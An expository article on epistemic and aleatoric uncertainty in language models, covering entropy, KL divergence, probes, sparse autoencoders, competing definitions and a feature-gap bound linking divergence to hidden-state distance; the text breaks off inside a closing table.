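# Epistemic uncertainty in language models and its traces in hidden activations

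## What a language model computes and what its uncertainty could be about

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a predictor's lack of knowledge, information or ability, and more of these would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variability in the thing predicted, so even a perfect predictor with the same input would have it. For example, a person who never learned the capital of Mongolia has epistemic uncertainty about it. Everyone has aleatoric uncertainty about the next roll of a fair die.

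A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. It can be unsure because it lacks knowledge or because the text could continue in several ways, and the probabilities may look the same in both cases. Researchers have therefore searched the vectors that the network computes before each prediction for traces of missing knowledge. Which traces they could find depends on how those vectors produce an answer.

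### From a question to a distribution

Suppose a language model is given the unfinished sentence "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of". (The lake is in Sweden.) Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a vector for each one. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. The smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on a family of models, has 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

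A layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, so the state at "of" can come to depend on "Vänern" and "lake". The feed-forward term works on one position at a time, and some researchers liken it to a lookup in memory. The running sum goes by the name of the residual stream.

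At the last token, the model rescales the final hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector per vocabulary token. This gives a score $z_i$ for every token $i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose only three tokens have scores high enough to matter: 2.303 for "Sweden", 2.197 for "Norway" and 0 for "Finland". Their exponentials are 10, 9 and 1, which sum to 20, so the probabilities are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. The system picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, it will write "Finland" one time in twenty on average, as fluently as it writes "Sweden".

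Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and $\ln N$ when $N$ tokens share it equally. For the three countries, it is 0.347 + 0.359 + 0.150 = 0.856 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

KL divergence compares two distributions. Let $p^*$ be the reference distribution, the one that a predictor without epistemic uncertainty would give. Then

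$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_i p^*_i \ln \frac{p^*_i}{p_i}$$

is zero when the model's distribution $p$ equals $p^*$ and positive otherwise. In the lake example $p^*$ puts everything on "Sweden", so the divergence is $\ln(1/0.50)$, or 0.693 nats. The order matters. With $p$ and $p^*$ swapped the result is infinite, because $p^*$ gives "Norway" no probability at all.

### One entropy, two causes

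*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two sentences in which a model wrote a word it had given a probability of only 5%. In "Vänern is the largest lake in Finland", the low probability on "Finland" is a warning sign, because there was a knowable answer and the model missed it. In "Sweden has beautiful lakes", the low probability on "lakes" is harmless, because many words fit there and the other 95% may be on words like "landscapes" or "cities".

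The arithmetic makes the problem plain. Give "landscapes" 0.50, "cities" 0.45 and "lakes" 0.05, and the entropy is 0.856 nats, exactly as before. But suppose writers really do continue the sentence in those proportions. Then $p^*$ equals $p$ and the KL divergence is zero, against 0.693 for the lake question. Entropy is a function of $p$ alone, and the difference between the two cases lies in $p^*$, which nobody can observe. (Ahdritz and colleagues let a larger model stand in for it.)

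Low entropy doesn't guarantee knowledge either. A model that puts 0.99 on "Finland" and 0.01 on "Sweden" has an entropy of 0.056 nats, but its divergence from $p^*$ is 4.6 nats. Definitions differ on whether confident error counts as uncertainty.

A model can be well calibrated and still be ignorant of a great deal, as long as it spreads its probabilities to match its ignorance. Ahdritz and colleagues note that models tend to be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, at least before fine-tuning, meaning that answers they give a probability of 30% are right about 30% of the time.

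*Why Don't You Know?* (2026), which tests uncertainty measures on matched versions of the same question, describes this confusion in general terms. If a question has $N$ equally good answers, a model that has learned all of them gives each a probability of $1/N$, and scoring an answer by its negative log-probability produces $\ln N$. One of the test questions is to name either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. A model that splits its probability evenly between them scores $\ln 2$, or 0.693, the same score the model unsure about Vänern would get for answering "Sweden".

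Ambiguous questions also don't fit neatly into the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The uncertainty is reducible, because the person asking can clarify the question, but the model need not lack any fact about the world. Under the definitions here it counts as aleatoric, because a perfect predictor with the same input would share it. *Why Don't You Know?* treats ambiguity as a separate source of uncertainty, partly because it fits the two categories poorly. The models in that study almost never asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous. They chose one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence.

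### Features and the tools for finding them

For every token, the small Llama model computes 32 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. Entropy reduces the output to one number, so the hidden states could contain a distinction that entropy loses.

Most of the search relies on the linear representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a network represents a feature, some property of the text or task, as a direction in activation space, and the feature is stronger the further a hidden state extends in that direction. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the classic example that subtracting the word vector for "Spain" from the one for "Madrid" and adding the one for "France" produces a vector close to "Paris". Features can outnumber dimensions if few are active at once, which researchers call superposition. *How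 Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features can in principle grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear readout has to recover each one.

The linear representation hypothesis remains a hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has good counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models lay out in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because it allows for any number of features that are not directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) complicates the counterexamples, since it finds that circles can emerge when a network compresses features that are each one-dimensional. The survey recommends that researchers state the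 model, layer, feature and dataset for every claim. That seems right for epistemic uncertainty too, because linear directions for sentiment or for a country's capital are weak grounds for expecting one for missing knowledge. Researchers who found a linear map from countries to capitals found none from companies to their chief executives, apparently because companies and their chief executives appear together less often in training data.

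A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. To build one, a researcher might run a model on a thousand questions, store the hidden state at the last token of each, label the states by whether the answer was right, and fit a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is high for one label and low for the other. If the probe succeeds on new questions, the label is decodable, meaning that the hidden states carry information that predicts it. Ferrando and colleagues stress that this does not show that later layers use the information. The probe may also have learned to detect something that only correlates with the label. For example, if most wrong answers are about obscure subjects, a probe that detects obscurity will do well. Failure is also hard to interpret, because the hidden states may carry the information in a form that the chosen labels don't match.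 Lee and colleagues recount the case of a model that learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%.

Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn, without labels, to approximate a hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, $x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$, with most of the coefficients $z_j$ at zero. Researchers then name a dictionary entry by looking at the texts that activate it. The resulting decomposition may be wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered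 43%. On activations from real models, autoencoders with key parts frozen at or near random values scored almost as well as fully trained ones (0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing). An entry named "uncertainty" therefore needs supporting evidence from outside the autoencoder.

Steering tests whether a direction has a causal effect on a model's output. The experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden states while the model runs, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, and observes how the output changes. For example, subtracting a direction for positive sentiment can turn a text negative. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of questions about a model's behavior and found that steering worked more reliably when the individual examples used to compute a direction gave similar directions.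 In earlier tests that Braun reviews, steering some inputs had no effect or the opposite of the intended effect. Strong steering can also degrade the text. Even when steering works cleanly, a direction that makes a model write "I don't know" more often could represent either missing knowledge or a habit of declining to answer.

### Scoring an uncertainty estimate

Researchers usually test an uncertainty measure, such as entropy or the output of a probe, by checking whether it is higher for a model's wrong answers than for its right ones. The model answers many questions, and a judge marks each answer right or wrong. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, suppose two wrong answers have uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.4,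 and two right answers have 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in three of the four wrong–right pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) measures how much a user gains by discarding the most uncertain answers. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) defines it as the uncertainty ranking's improvement over random rejection, divided by an ideal ranking's improvement. The ratio is 1 for an ideal ranking, 0 for random rejection, and negative when right answers tend to get higher uncertainty than wrong ones.

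In the example with four answers, accuracy starts at 1/2. Discarding one, two and then three answers, most uncertain first, gives accuracies of 2/3, 1/2 and 1. An ideal order would give 2/3, 1 and 1, and a random order would give 1/2 on average throughout. The gains over random add up to 0.67 for the actual order and 1.17 for the ideal one, so the PRR is 0.57. If only the first half of the rejections count, it falls to 0.25. PRR values from different papers are often not comparable because the papers use different cutoffs. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) counts only the first 50% of rejections, *Why Don't You Know?* stops at 75%, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) covers the whole range.

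*Why Don't You Know?* tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models. All 16 had a lower average PRR on questions with several right answers than on versions of the same questions with a single right answer. For the plain probability of the model's answer, the average was 0.42 with several right answers and 0.58 with one.

A measure can score well on both metrics by predicting errors, even if it doesn't detect missing knowledge. For example, it could get a high AUROC by tracking how famous the subject is or how long the answer is.

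### Forms that missing knowledge might take

If a model lacks the fact about Vänern, the trace in its hidden states might be an absence. In a model that has the fact, the lake's name would presumably activate features related to Sweden, and those features would stay inactive in a model that lacks it. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of epistemic uncertainty on gaps of this sort, relative to an ideal model. Absences are hard to detect because an inactive feature looks the same whether or not the question should have activated it, so someone has to work out which features should have been active.

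The model might instead have a feature that becomes active when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Ahdritz and colleagues lean toward this view, though they are openly puzzled. Their probes kept working on text very different from the training examples, which led them to suggest that models may "natively encode" epistemic uncertainty. Training could plausibly produce such a feature. Copying the country's name is likely to be right when an earlier passage places Vänern in Sweden, but after a passage that calls Sweden's landscapes beautiful, the next writer may well praise something else. A network that treats these cases differently will predict text better.

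The hidden state may also hold several hypotheses at once. Lombardo and colleagues fitted a map from each layer's hidden states to the final prediction, for eight models. In the two largest, the token that the model would eventually predict already ranked first at layer 1 about 20% of the time, out of a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. On their reading, early layers superimpose a set of candidates, and a long middle stretch, 59% of the depth on average, narrows the set. If so, a model that doesn't know the answer might still have "Sweden", "Norway" and "Finland" as candidates at the end. But "landscapes" and "cities" also remain when both are valid continuations, so counting the remaining candidates, like measuring entropy, doesn't distinguish ignorance from a choice between valid continuations.

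A failed probe is consistent with at least three explanations. The hidden states may hold no mark of the error, because a model that absorbed a falsehood from its training data could process it just as it processes a truth. The information could also be present in a form that linear tools miss. Or the experimenter could be looking for the wrong feature, as the researchers who first probed for black and white stones were.

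## Competing definitions of epistemic uncertainty for a language model

To check whether a probe detects epistemic uncertainty, a researcher needs a number to compare its output with. Researchers use at least four formulas for this number, and these can give completely different values for the same model and question.

Papers use the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" inconsistently. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses a judge model to label wrong answers "epistemic" if they are confidently worded and "aleatoric" if they hedge or admit ignorance. Most researchers would call admitted ignorance epistemic, so a reader who skips the definitions could take a result in these terms to mean nearly the opposite of what it does.

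### Disagreement among plausible models

Training data never single out one network. Many settings of the weights would fit the data about equally well, and they may answer a new question differently. Let $\theta$ stand for one such setting, $p_\theta$ for its distribution over answers, and $\bar p$ for the average of these distributions. The standard formula in machine learning is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model:

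$$I = H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_\theta[H(p_\theta)]$$

The entropy of the models' average prediction is the total uncertainty. If someone revealed which model was right, that model's entropy would remain, so the average of the individual entropies counts as aleatoric and the difference as epistemic. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) traces this use of entropy to work by Houlsby and colleagues in 2011 on choosing which examples to label next. A label is most useful where plausible models disagree. The formula also needs no reference distribution, which is a major practical advantage.

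Suppose two models are asked whether Vänern is in Sweden or Norway. If both assign each answer a probability of 0.5, the entropy of their average distribution is 0.693 nats, and so is the entropy of each model's own distribution, so the mutual information is zero. If one model assigns all its probability to "Sweden" and the other assigns all of it to "Norway", the average distribution is the same, but the individual entropies are zero, so the mutual information is 0.693 nats. Two models that have never learned where Vänern is, and that both split their probability evenly, therefore have no epistemic uncertainty by this formula.

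Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. Their main example is a learner who knows nothing about some yes/no process and considers every probability of "yes" between 0 and 1 equally likely. Nearly everyone would want this learner's epistemic uncertainty to be maximal, but mutual information is 0.19 nats, with another 0.50 counted as aleatoric. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats for a learner who arguably knows more, because they are sure that the outcome is fixed and only don't know whether it is "yes" or "no".

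If the process might be noisy, the learner should expect some uncertainty to remain even after finding out the true probability, and 0.50 nats is the right amount to expect. So the formula is a sensible measure of how much knowing the right model would help, which is different from how little the learner knows.

The estimates can also be inaccurate. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on growing shares of the same data. The aleatoric part should depend on the images, not on how many of them the classifier has seen, but in three of four cases the estimate started high and fell as data was added, presumably because it included some epistemic uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain why such errors are to be expected. On their account, mutual information is only an estimate of how much a model's entropy would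 fall after unlimited new data, and it relies on the model's own predictions of those data, which are poor when the model has seen little data. Even in toy problems where they could calculate the true reduction exactly, the estimate was often far off.

In practice researchers can't average over all plausible networks, so they train a few and measure how much these disagree. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this disagreement need not match the mutual information it is meant to approximate. If training reliably drives every network to the same predictor, disagreement falls to zero even when the mutual information stays positive. If the networks have room to fit the data in different ways, disagreement reflects their random starting weights, and a training setting determines its scale. For language models the first problem seems more serious, since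 models trained on much the same web text may well share a gap or a falsehood and agree about it.

A released language model is also just one set of weights, and with a single $\theta$ the formula always gives zero. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, point out that a single model cannot express epistemic uncertainty in these terms, so the zero doesn't show that the model has none.

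### Distance from a reference distribution

The alternative is to compare the model with the truth instead of with other models. Kotelevskii and colleagues (2024), in *From Risk to Uncertainty*, start from a predictor's expected loss. Even the best possible predictor would suffer some loss, because outcomes vary, and they count that part as aleatoric. Whatever the actual predictor loses on top of it is epistemic. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, the expected loss is the cross-entropy, and it splits exactly:

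$$-\sum_i p^*_i \ln p_i = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Bakman and colleagues apply this to each token a language model writes, as the first step towards a bound in terms of hidden states. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) applies it to whole answers, after grouping those that mean the same thing. When a question has one true answer, $H(p^*)$ is zero and the epistemic part reduces to $-\ln p(\text{correct})$.

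Applied to the averaged prediction of the same two models, the formula ignores the difference that mutual information picks up and responds to one that mutual information misses:

| Value in nats | Both models say 50/50 | Each model is certain of a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.693 |
| KL divergence from a 50/50 reference | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence from a single true answer | 0.693 | 0.693 |

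In both columns, the averaged prediction matches the reference exactly for a fair coin toss but falls short by 0.693 nats for the question about Vänern. The averaging matters for the coin toss. Each of the two certain models alone is infinitely far from the reference, because it gives zero probability to an outcome that occurs half the time.

One objection to this formula is that nobody can observe $p^*$. Another is that it may measure something other than uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues distinguish a model's uncertainty, which depends only on its beliefs, from its performance, which depends on how those beliefs compare with an outside reference. They would count $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p)$ as a measure of performance, because it is the extra loss from acting on the model's beliefs instead of the reference. They consider such comparisons crucial, but would not call the result the model's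 uncertainty.

A model's distance from $p^*$ depends on the world as well as the model, so a probe on hidden states can estimate it only to the extent that it correlates with something inside the model. Suppose a country elects a new prime minister after a model's training ends. The right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes, and so does the model's distance from $p^*$, but the model's weights and its hidden states for that question stay the same.

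The model that is nearly certain of "Finland" has a great deal of epistemic uncertainty by this definition. That is acceptable if the aim is to measure missing knowledge, but odd if it is to measure doubt.

### The same distance in reverse

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, swap the two distributions:

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p^*_i = \underbrace{H(p)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

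The aleatoric part is now the entropy of the model's own distribution. Schweighofer and colleagues defend this by treating aleatoric uncertainty as a property of the model that makes the prediction, because drawing answers from a probabilistic model itself involves chance. The epistemic part is the additional uncertainty from using that model instead of the true one. They also find this order more useful in practice, because the measure can then change with the model that makes the prediction.

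Reversing the divergence has some appeal for a system that writes by sampling. Tomov and colleagues include the question of naming one princess in the film *Frozen*, and their reference distribution gives "Elsa" probability 0.67 and "Anna" 0.33. A model that always answers "Elsa" is always right, but $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p)$ is infinite because the model never says "Anna". The reversed divergence is only $-\ln 0.67$, or 0.40 nats. It penalizes a model much more for giving answers that are unlikely under the reference than for leaving out good ones.

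Bakman and colleagues object that the reversed formula makes aleatoric uncertainty depend on how the network was trained. A network trained with absurd settings, such as a far too high learning rate, may answer nearly at random. Its entropy is then very high, so the formula gives a large aleatoric uncertainty even if the data are clean. They add that different random seeds produce different networks from the same data, so the properties of any one network cannot show how noisy the data are.

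Suppose the reference puts 0.99 on one answer and 0.01 on another, and the botched model puts 0.5 on each. With the reference first, the aleatoric part is 0.056 nats and the epistemic part is 0.637. With the order reversed, they are 0.693 and 1.61. The reversed epistemic term is still high, as it should be for a bad model, but the aleatoric term is twelve times too large for a question with almost no randomness.

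The disagreement is partly about whether "aleatoric" should describe the data or the act of predicting. Mutual information doesn't settle which order of the KL divergence to use, because it is a special case of both. It equals the average of $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\|\bar p)$. Vashurin and colleagues, following Kotelevskii and colleagues, read each $p_\theta$ as a candidate for the truth and $\bar p$ as the predictor, whereas Schweighofer and colleagues read $p_\theta$ as the predictor and $\bar p$ as an approximation of the truth.

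### Whatever further information would remove

People often gloss epistemic uncertainty as the reducible kind, and one can turn that gloss into a definition. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, call uncertainty epistemic if some available experiment would reduce it. For a language model, the experiment can be anything that adds text to the prompt. With $X$ for the prompt, $Y$ for the answer and $C$ for the added context, the reducible part is

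$$I[Y|X;C] = H[P(Y|X)] - \mathbb{E}_C\, H[P(Y|X,C)]$$

The context can be a clarification from the user, a different wording of the instructions or a set of worked examples, and the amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on which is used. Varying the weights instead of the context recovers the definition based on uncertainty about parameters. The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty therefore depends on what one can vary or measure. A coin toss is normally a standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, but someone who could measure the coin's full physical state would predict it better than chance, so for that person part of the uncertainty is epistemic.

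Young shows that the qualification about equipment is necessary. Suppose a hidden fair coin toss determines the answer to every type B question. The training examples are all of type A, whose answers are random and independent of the toss. The mutual information for a type B question stays at 0.693 nats however many type A examples the learner collects, but a single type B example brings it to zero. So "the mutual information" and "the part that more training data would remove" cannot both define epistemic uncertainty. The analogue for a language model would be a fact that no web page states, where asking the right person once would remove the uncertainty but training on more web pages would not.

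Clarification is where this definition causes the most trouble. Suppose a user asks "Who won the race?", has one of two races in mind, and the model knows both winners. Its entropy is 0.693 nats, and naming the race would bring it to zero. Bairu Hou and colleagues proposed in 2024 to measure such cases by generating possible clarifications and seeing how much the answers vary between them. Three groups of researchers now give the same two quantities different names:

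| | What clarification removes | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | aleatoric | epistemic |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | epistemic | aleatoric, relative to clarification |
| Vashurin and colleagues | "specification", a part of the aleatoric | residual aleatoric |

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues accuse Hou and colleagues of contradicting themselves by calling the uncertainty aleatoric, which should mean irreducible, and then proposing to reduce it by asking the user. Vashurin and colleagues reply in effect that "irreducible" means irreducible given the current prompt. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating classifiers, similarly holds that someone who knew the exact distribution of outcomes for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty, although measuring more features of the input could still reduce the aleatoric uncertainty.

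Under the formula of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, specifying which race is meant and providing a document that places Lake Vänern in Sweden both reduce uncertainty. Only the document supplies missing knowledge in the sense that matters for the hidden-state experiments, because a perfect predictor would already know where Vänern is but would still need to be told which race was meant.

The formula also measures confidence, not correctness. A model that is wrongly certain that Vänern is in Finland has no entropy left to reduce, so by this definition it has no epistemic uncertainty. A false document that makes an unsure model confident would reduce its entropy just as well as a true one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge a further limitation, that someone has to think of a source of uncertainty before designing an experiment to measure it.

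### What the reference distribution refers to

The definitions based on $p^*$ avoid some of these problems, but they leave open what $p^*$ is. There are at least three candidates.

Tomov and colleagues use the frequencies of answers in the training text as the reference distribution. If 188 passages name Elsa as a princess in *Frozen* and 91 name Anna, "Elsa" gets a probability of 0.67. They count passages in English Wikipedia because the models' developers don't publish their training data. They argue that an ideal model with unlimited data would reproduce the distribution it trained on, so any uncertainty that model still has is aleatoric, whereas outside annotations may diverge from that distribution. Bickford Smith and colleagues caution that what a real learning method would come to believe after unlimited data need not match the process that generated the data.

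Basing $p^*$ on the facts of the world is natural when answers are graded as right or wrong. $p^*$ then puts all its probability on "Sweden". But the facts do little to determine how "Sweden has beautiful" should continue, since no continuation is the true one, and frequencies are almost the only basis for $p^*$ there.

Bakman and colleagues define $p^*$ as the behavior of an ideal model, with no uncertainty due to limited data, poor architecture, imperfect training or insufficient instruction tuning. This resembles the belief of an ideal reader who weighs the evidence instead of counting passages, so the definition depends on how much that reader has read.

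For a question like the one about Vänern the candidates agree closely enough. A common falsehood separates them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the passages in the training text that discuss the matter claim people use only ten percent of their brains, and 20% correctly deny it. An ideal reader of the same text notices that the denials come from neurologists and gives the myth 2%. Model A repeats the proportions of the text, and model B agrees with the ideal reader. Their divergences $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p)$ in nats are:

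| Reference distribution | Model A (myth 0.80) | Model B (myth 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of the training text | 0 | 2.63 |
| Facts of the world | 1.61 | 0.02 |
| Belief of an ideal reader | 1.48 | 0 |

If frequencies are the reference, model A is missing no knowledge, while model B, which recognizes that the myth is false, counts as very ignorant. The other two references give the opposite result. A probe trained on the first row's labels would have to give model B a high uncertainty score for being right.

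A model's divergence from the facts also differs from its divergence from an ideal reader when the text doesn't contain the answer. If nobody has published a certain person's birthday, an ideal reader of everything published would give each of 365 days equal probability. A model that does the same has a divergence of zero from the reader and of $\ln 365$, or 5.9 nats, from the facts. Whether the model "lacks knowledge" depends on whether the question is about its use of its training data or about what it could tell a user. The facts are the better reference for epistemic uncertainty here, since learning the date would remove the uncertainty.

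### Are two categories enough?

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty "too crude" for language models. It proposes sorting uncertainty by where variation enters as a model writes an answer. The source can be the input (such as an ambiguous or reworded prompt), the parameters, the distribution over the next token, or decoding, the procedure that picks tokens from that distribution. Developers could then see which component to fix, which they can't tell from the two broad categories.

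The four-source scheme is useful for engineering, but it cannot replace the distinction between missing knowledge and real variety, because uncertainty from a single source can reflect either. An even split between two tokens counts as token-level uncertainty whether the model is ignorant or the sentence can continue in two ways. Picking the most probable token every time removes the variation from decoding but does not reduce the model's ignorance.

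Bickford Smith and colleagues make the deeper criticism that two terms, "aleatoric" and "epistemic", cannot cover everything researchers want to discuss, which includes a model's present uncertainty, how much of it new data would remove, how well the model predicts and how varied the data are. They propose that researchers instead specify a loss function, a learning method and a policy for gathering data, which together determine how much uncertainty is reducible. The proposal is rigorous but hard to apply to a large language model, because the reducible uncertainty depends on what the model would predict after further training that will not take place.

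Vashurin and colleagues keep the old categories and split one of them. Let $z$ be what the user really meant, and $p^*_z$ the reference distribution once that is known. Then the expected loss has three parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z H(p^*_z)}_{\text{residual aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z \mathrm{KL}(p^*_z \,\|\, p^*)}_{\text{specification}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

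Asking the user for clarification reduces the specification part of the uncertainty, improving the model reduces the epistemic part, and only declining to answer avoids the remaining part. The estimates of these parts come from having a language model write five possible clarifications of each input and running small ensembles of models on all of them. One test used 1,000 reading passages, each paired with a copy with the key information removed. The specification estimate distinguished the altered passages from the originals with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79, compared with 0.52 to 0.53 for the epistemic estimate. On naturally ambiguous questions, its AUROC was lower, at 0.60 to 0.67, but still higher than those of the other two estimates.

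Their results on wrong answers fit the labels less well. Of the three estimates, residual aleatoric uncertainty predicted errors best in five of six text settings, and the epistemic estimate usually did much worse. On the unambiguous factual questions in one dataset, for example, one ensemble's AUROC was 0.81 for the residual aleatoric estimate and 0.68 for the epistemic estimate. But these questions have a single right answer, so they should have hardly any residual aleatoric uncertainty. Most likely, the residual aleatoric estimate includes much of the models' ignorance, a problem Wimmer and colleagues also found in image classifiers. The three-part formula is mathematically sound, but estimates of its terms can still misclassify missing knowledge.

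The argument for keeping the two categories is that people may act differently depending on which kind of uncertainty they face. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), gives the example of a weather forecaster who is very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, and who on another day offers 20% as a best guess from little data. A single probability cannot express this difference in confidence. According to the survey, the difference may not matter to someone who has to decide at once. It does matter to anyone who could wait, look something up or ask an expert.

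*The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a study of AI systems that prescribe medicine, tested whether clinicians distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty without being told the terms. It showed them one case of each. About 60% said the two cases called for fundamentally different approaches, and another 10% saw minor differences. In the aleatoric case, 71% wanted the system to summarize the competing options and 15% wanted it to abstain. In the epistemic case, 37% wanted the summary and 47% wanted the system to abstain.

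## The feature-gap account: missing knowledge as distance between hidden states

Bakman and colleagues (ICLR 2026) start from the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p)$ and try to express it in terms of hidden states. The reference distribution $p^*$ is only a list of probabilities, so it has no hidden state to compare with the model's. They therefore replace $p^*$ with something that does have hidden states, derive a bound, and interpret the bound as a set of differences between features.

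### The same network with the best possible prompt

The replacement is the model itself, given better instructions. Let $s$ be a sequence of tokens placed before the input $x$. The best prompt is

$$s^* = \arg\min_s \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p(\cdot|x,s)\big)$$

or in words, the prompt that brings the model's predictions closest to the reference distribution, averaged over all the inputs a language model might receive. The network with $s^*$ in front of its input is the ideal model. Write $q$ for its distribution over the next token and $h^*$ for its final hidden state, and $p$ and $h$ for the same network without the prompt. The weights are the same in both cases and only the activations differ.

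A larger, better-informed model might come closer to $p^*$, but the difference between its hidden states and the smaller model's would be meaningless, because the two networks use different coordinates. Fitting a linear map between them may not help either. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have almost identical output distributions even when no linear map relates their final hidden states. Within one network, $h^*$ and $h$ pass through the same unembedding matrix, so the difference $h^* - h$ has a definite meaning.

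Nobody can find $s^*$ in practice, but the derivation only needs it to exist. The number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length, and *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that the search is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

### From divergence to distance

Let $W$ be the unembedding matrix and let $f(z) = \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$, the log-sum-exp function. Then the model's log-probability for token $i$ is $(Wh)_i - f(Wh)$, and the divergence between the two runs becomes

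$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \sum_i q_i\big[(Wh^*)_i - (Wh)_i\big] + \big[f(Wh) - f(Wh^*)\big]$$

The first term is a weighted average of the differences between the two runs' scores. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, none of these differences can exceed the length of the vector $W(h^*-h)$. That length is at most $\|W\|\,\|h^*-h\|$, where $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch any vector.

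For the second term, Bakman and colleagues use the mean value theorem. The gradient of $f$ is the softmax function, so some point $c$ on the line between the two score vectors satisfies

$$f(Wh) - f(Wh^*) = \mathrm{softmax}(c)\cdot(Wh - Wh^*)$$

A vector of probabilities has length at most 1, so Cauchy–Schwarz gives the same limit as before. Adding the two limits gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) \le 2\,\|W\|\,\|h^*-h\|$$

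Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "Sweden" and "Norway", and $W$ is the identity matrix, so that hidden states are simply scores and $\|W\| = 1$. Let the ideal model's state be $h^* = (3, 0)$, which gives "Sweden" a probability of 0.953. Four possible states of the actual model compare with it as follows:

| Actual state $h$ | Probability of "Sweden" | Distance from $h^*$ | Bound on KL | KL in nats |
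|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.881 | 1 | 2 | 0.03 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 2 | 4 | 0.17 |
| (0, 3) | 0.047 | 4.2 | 8.5 | 2.72 |
| (13, 10) | 0.953 | 14.1 | 28.3 | 0 |

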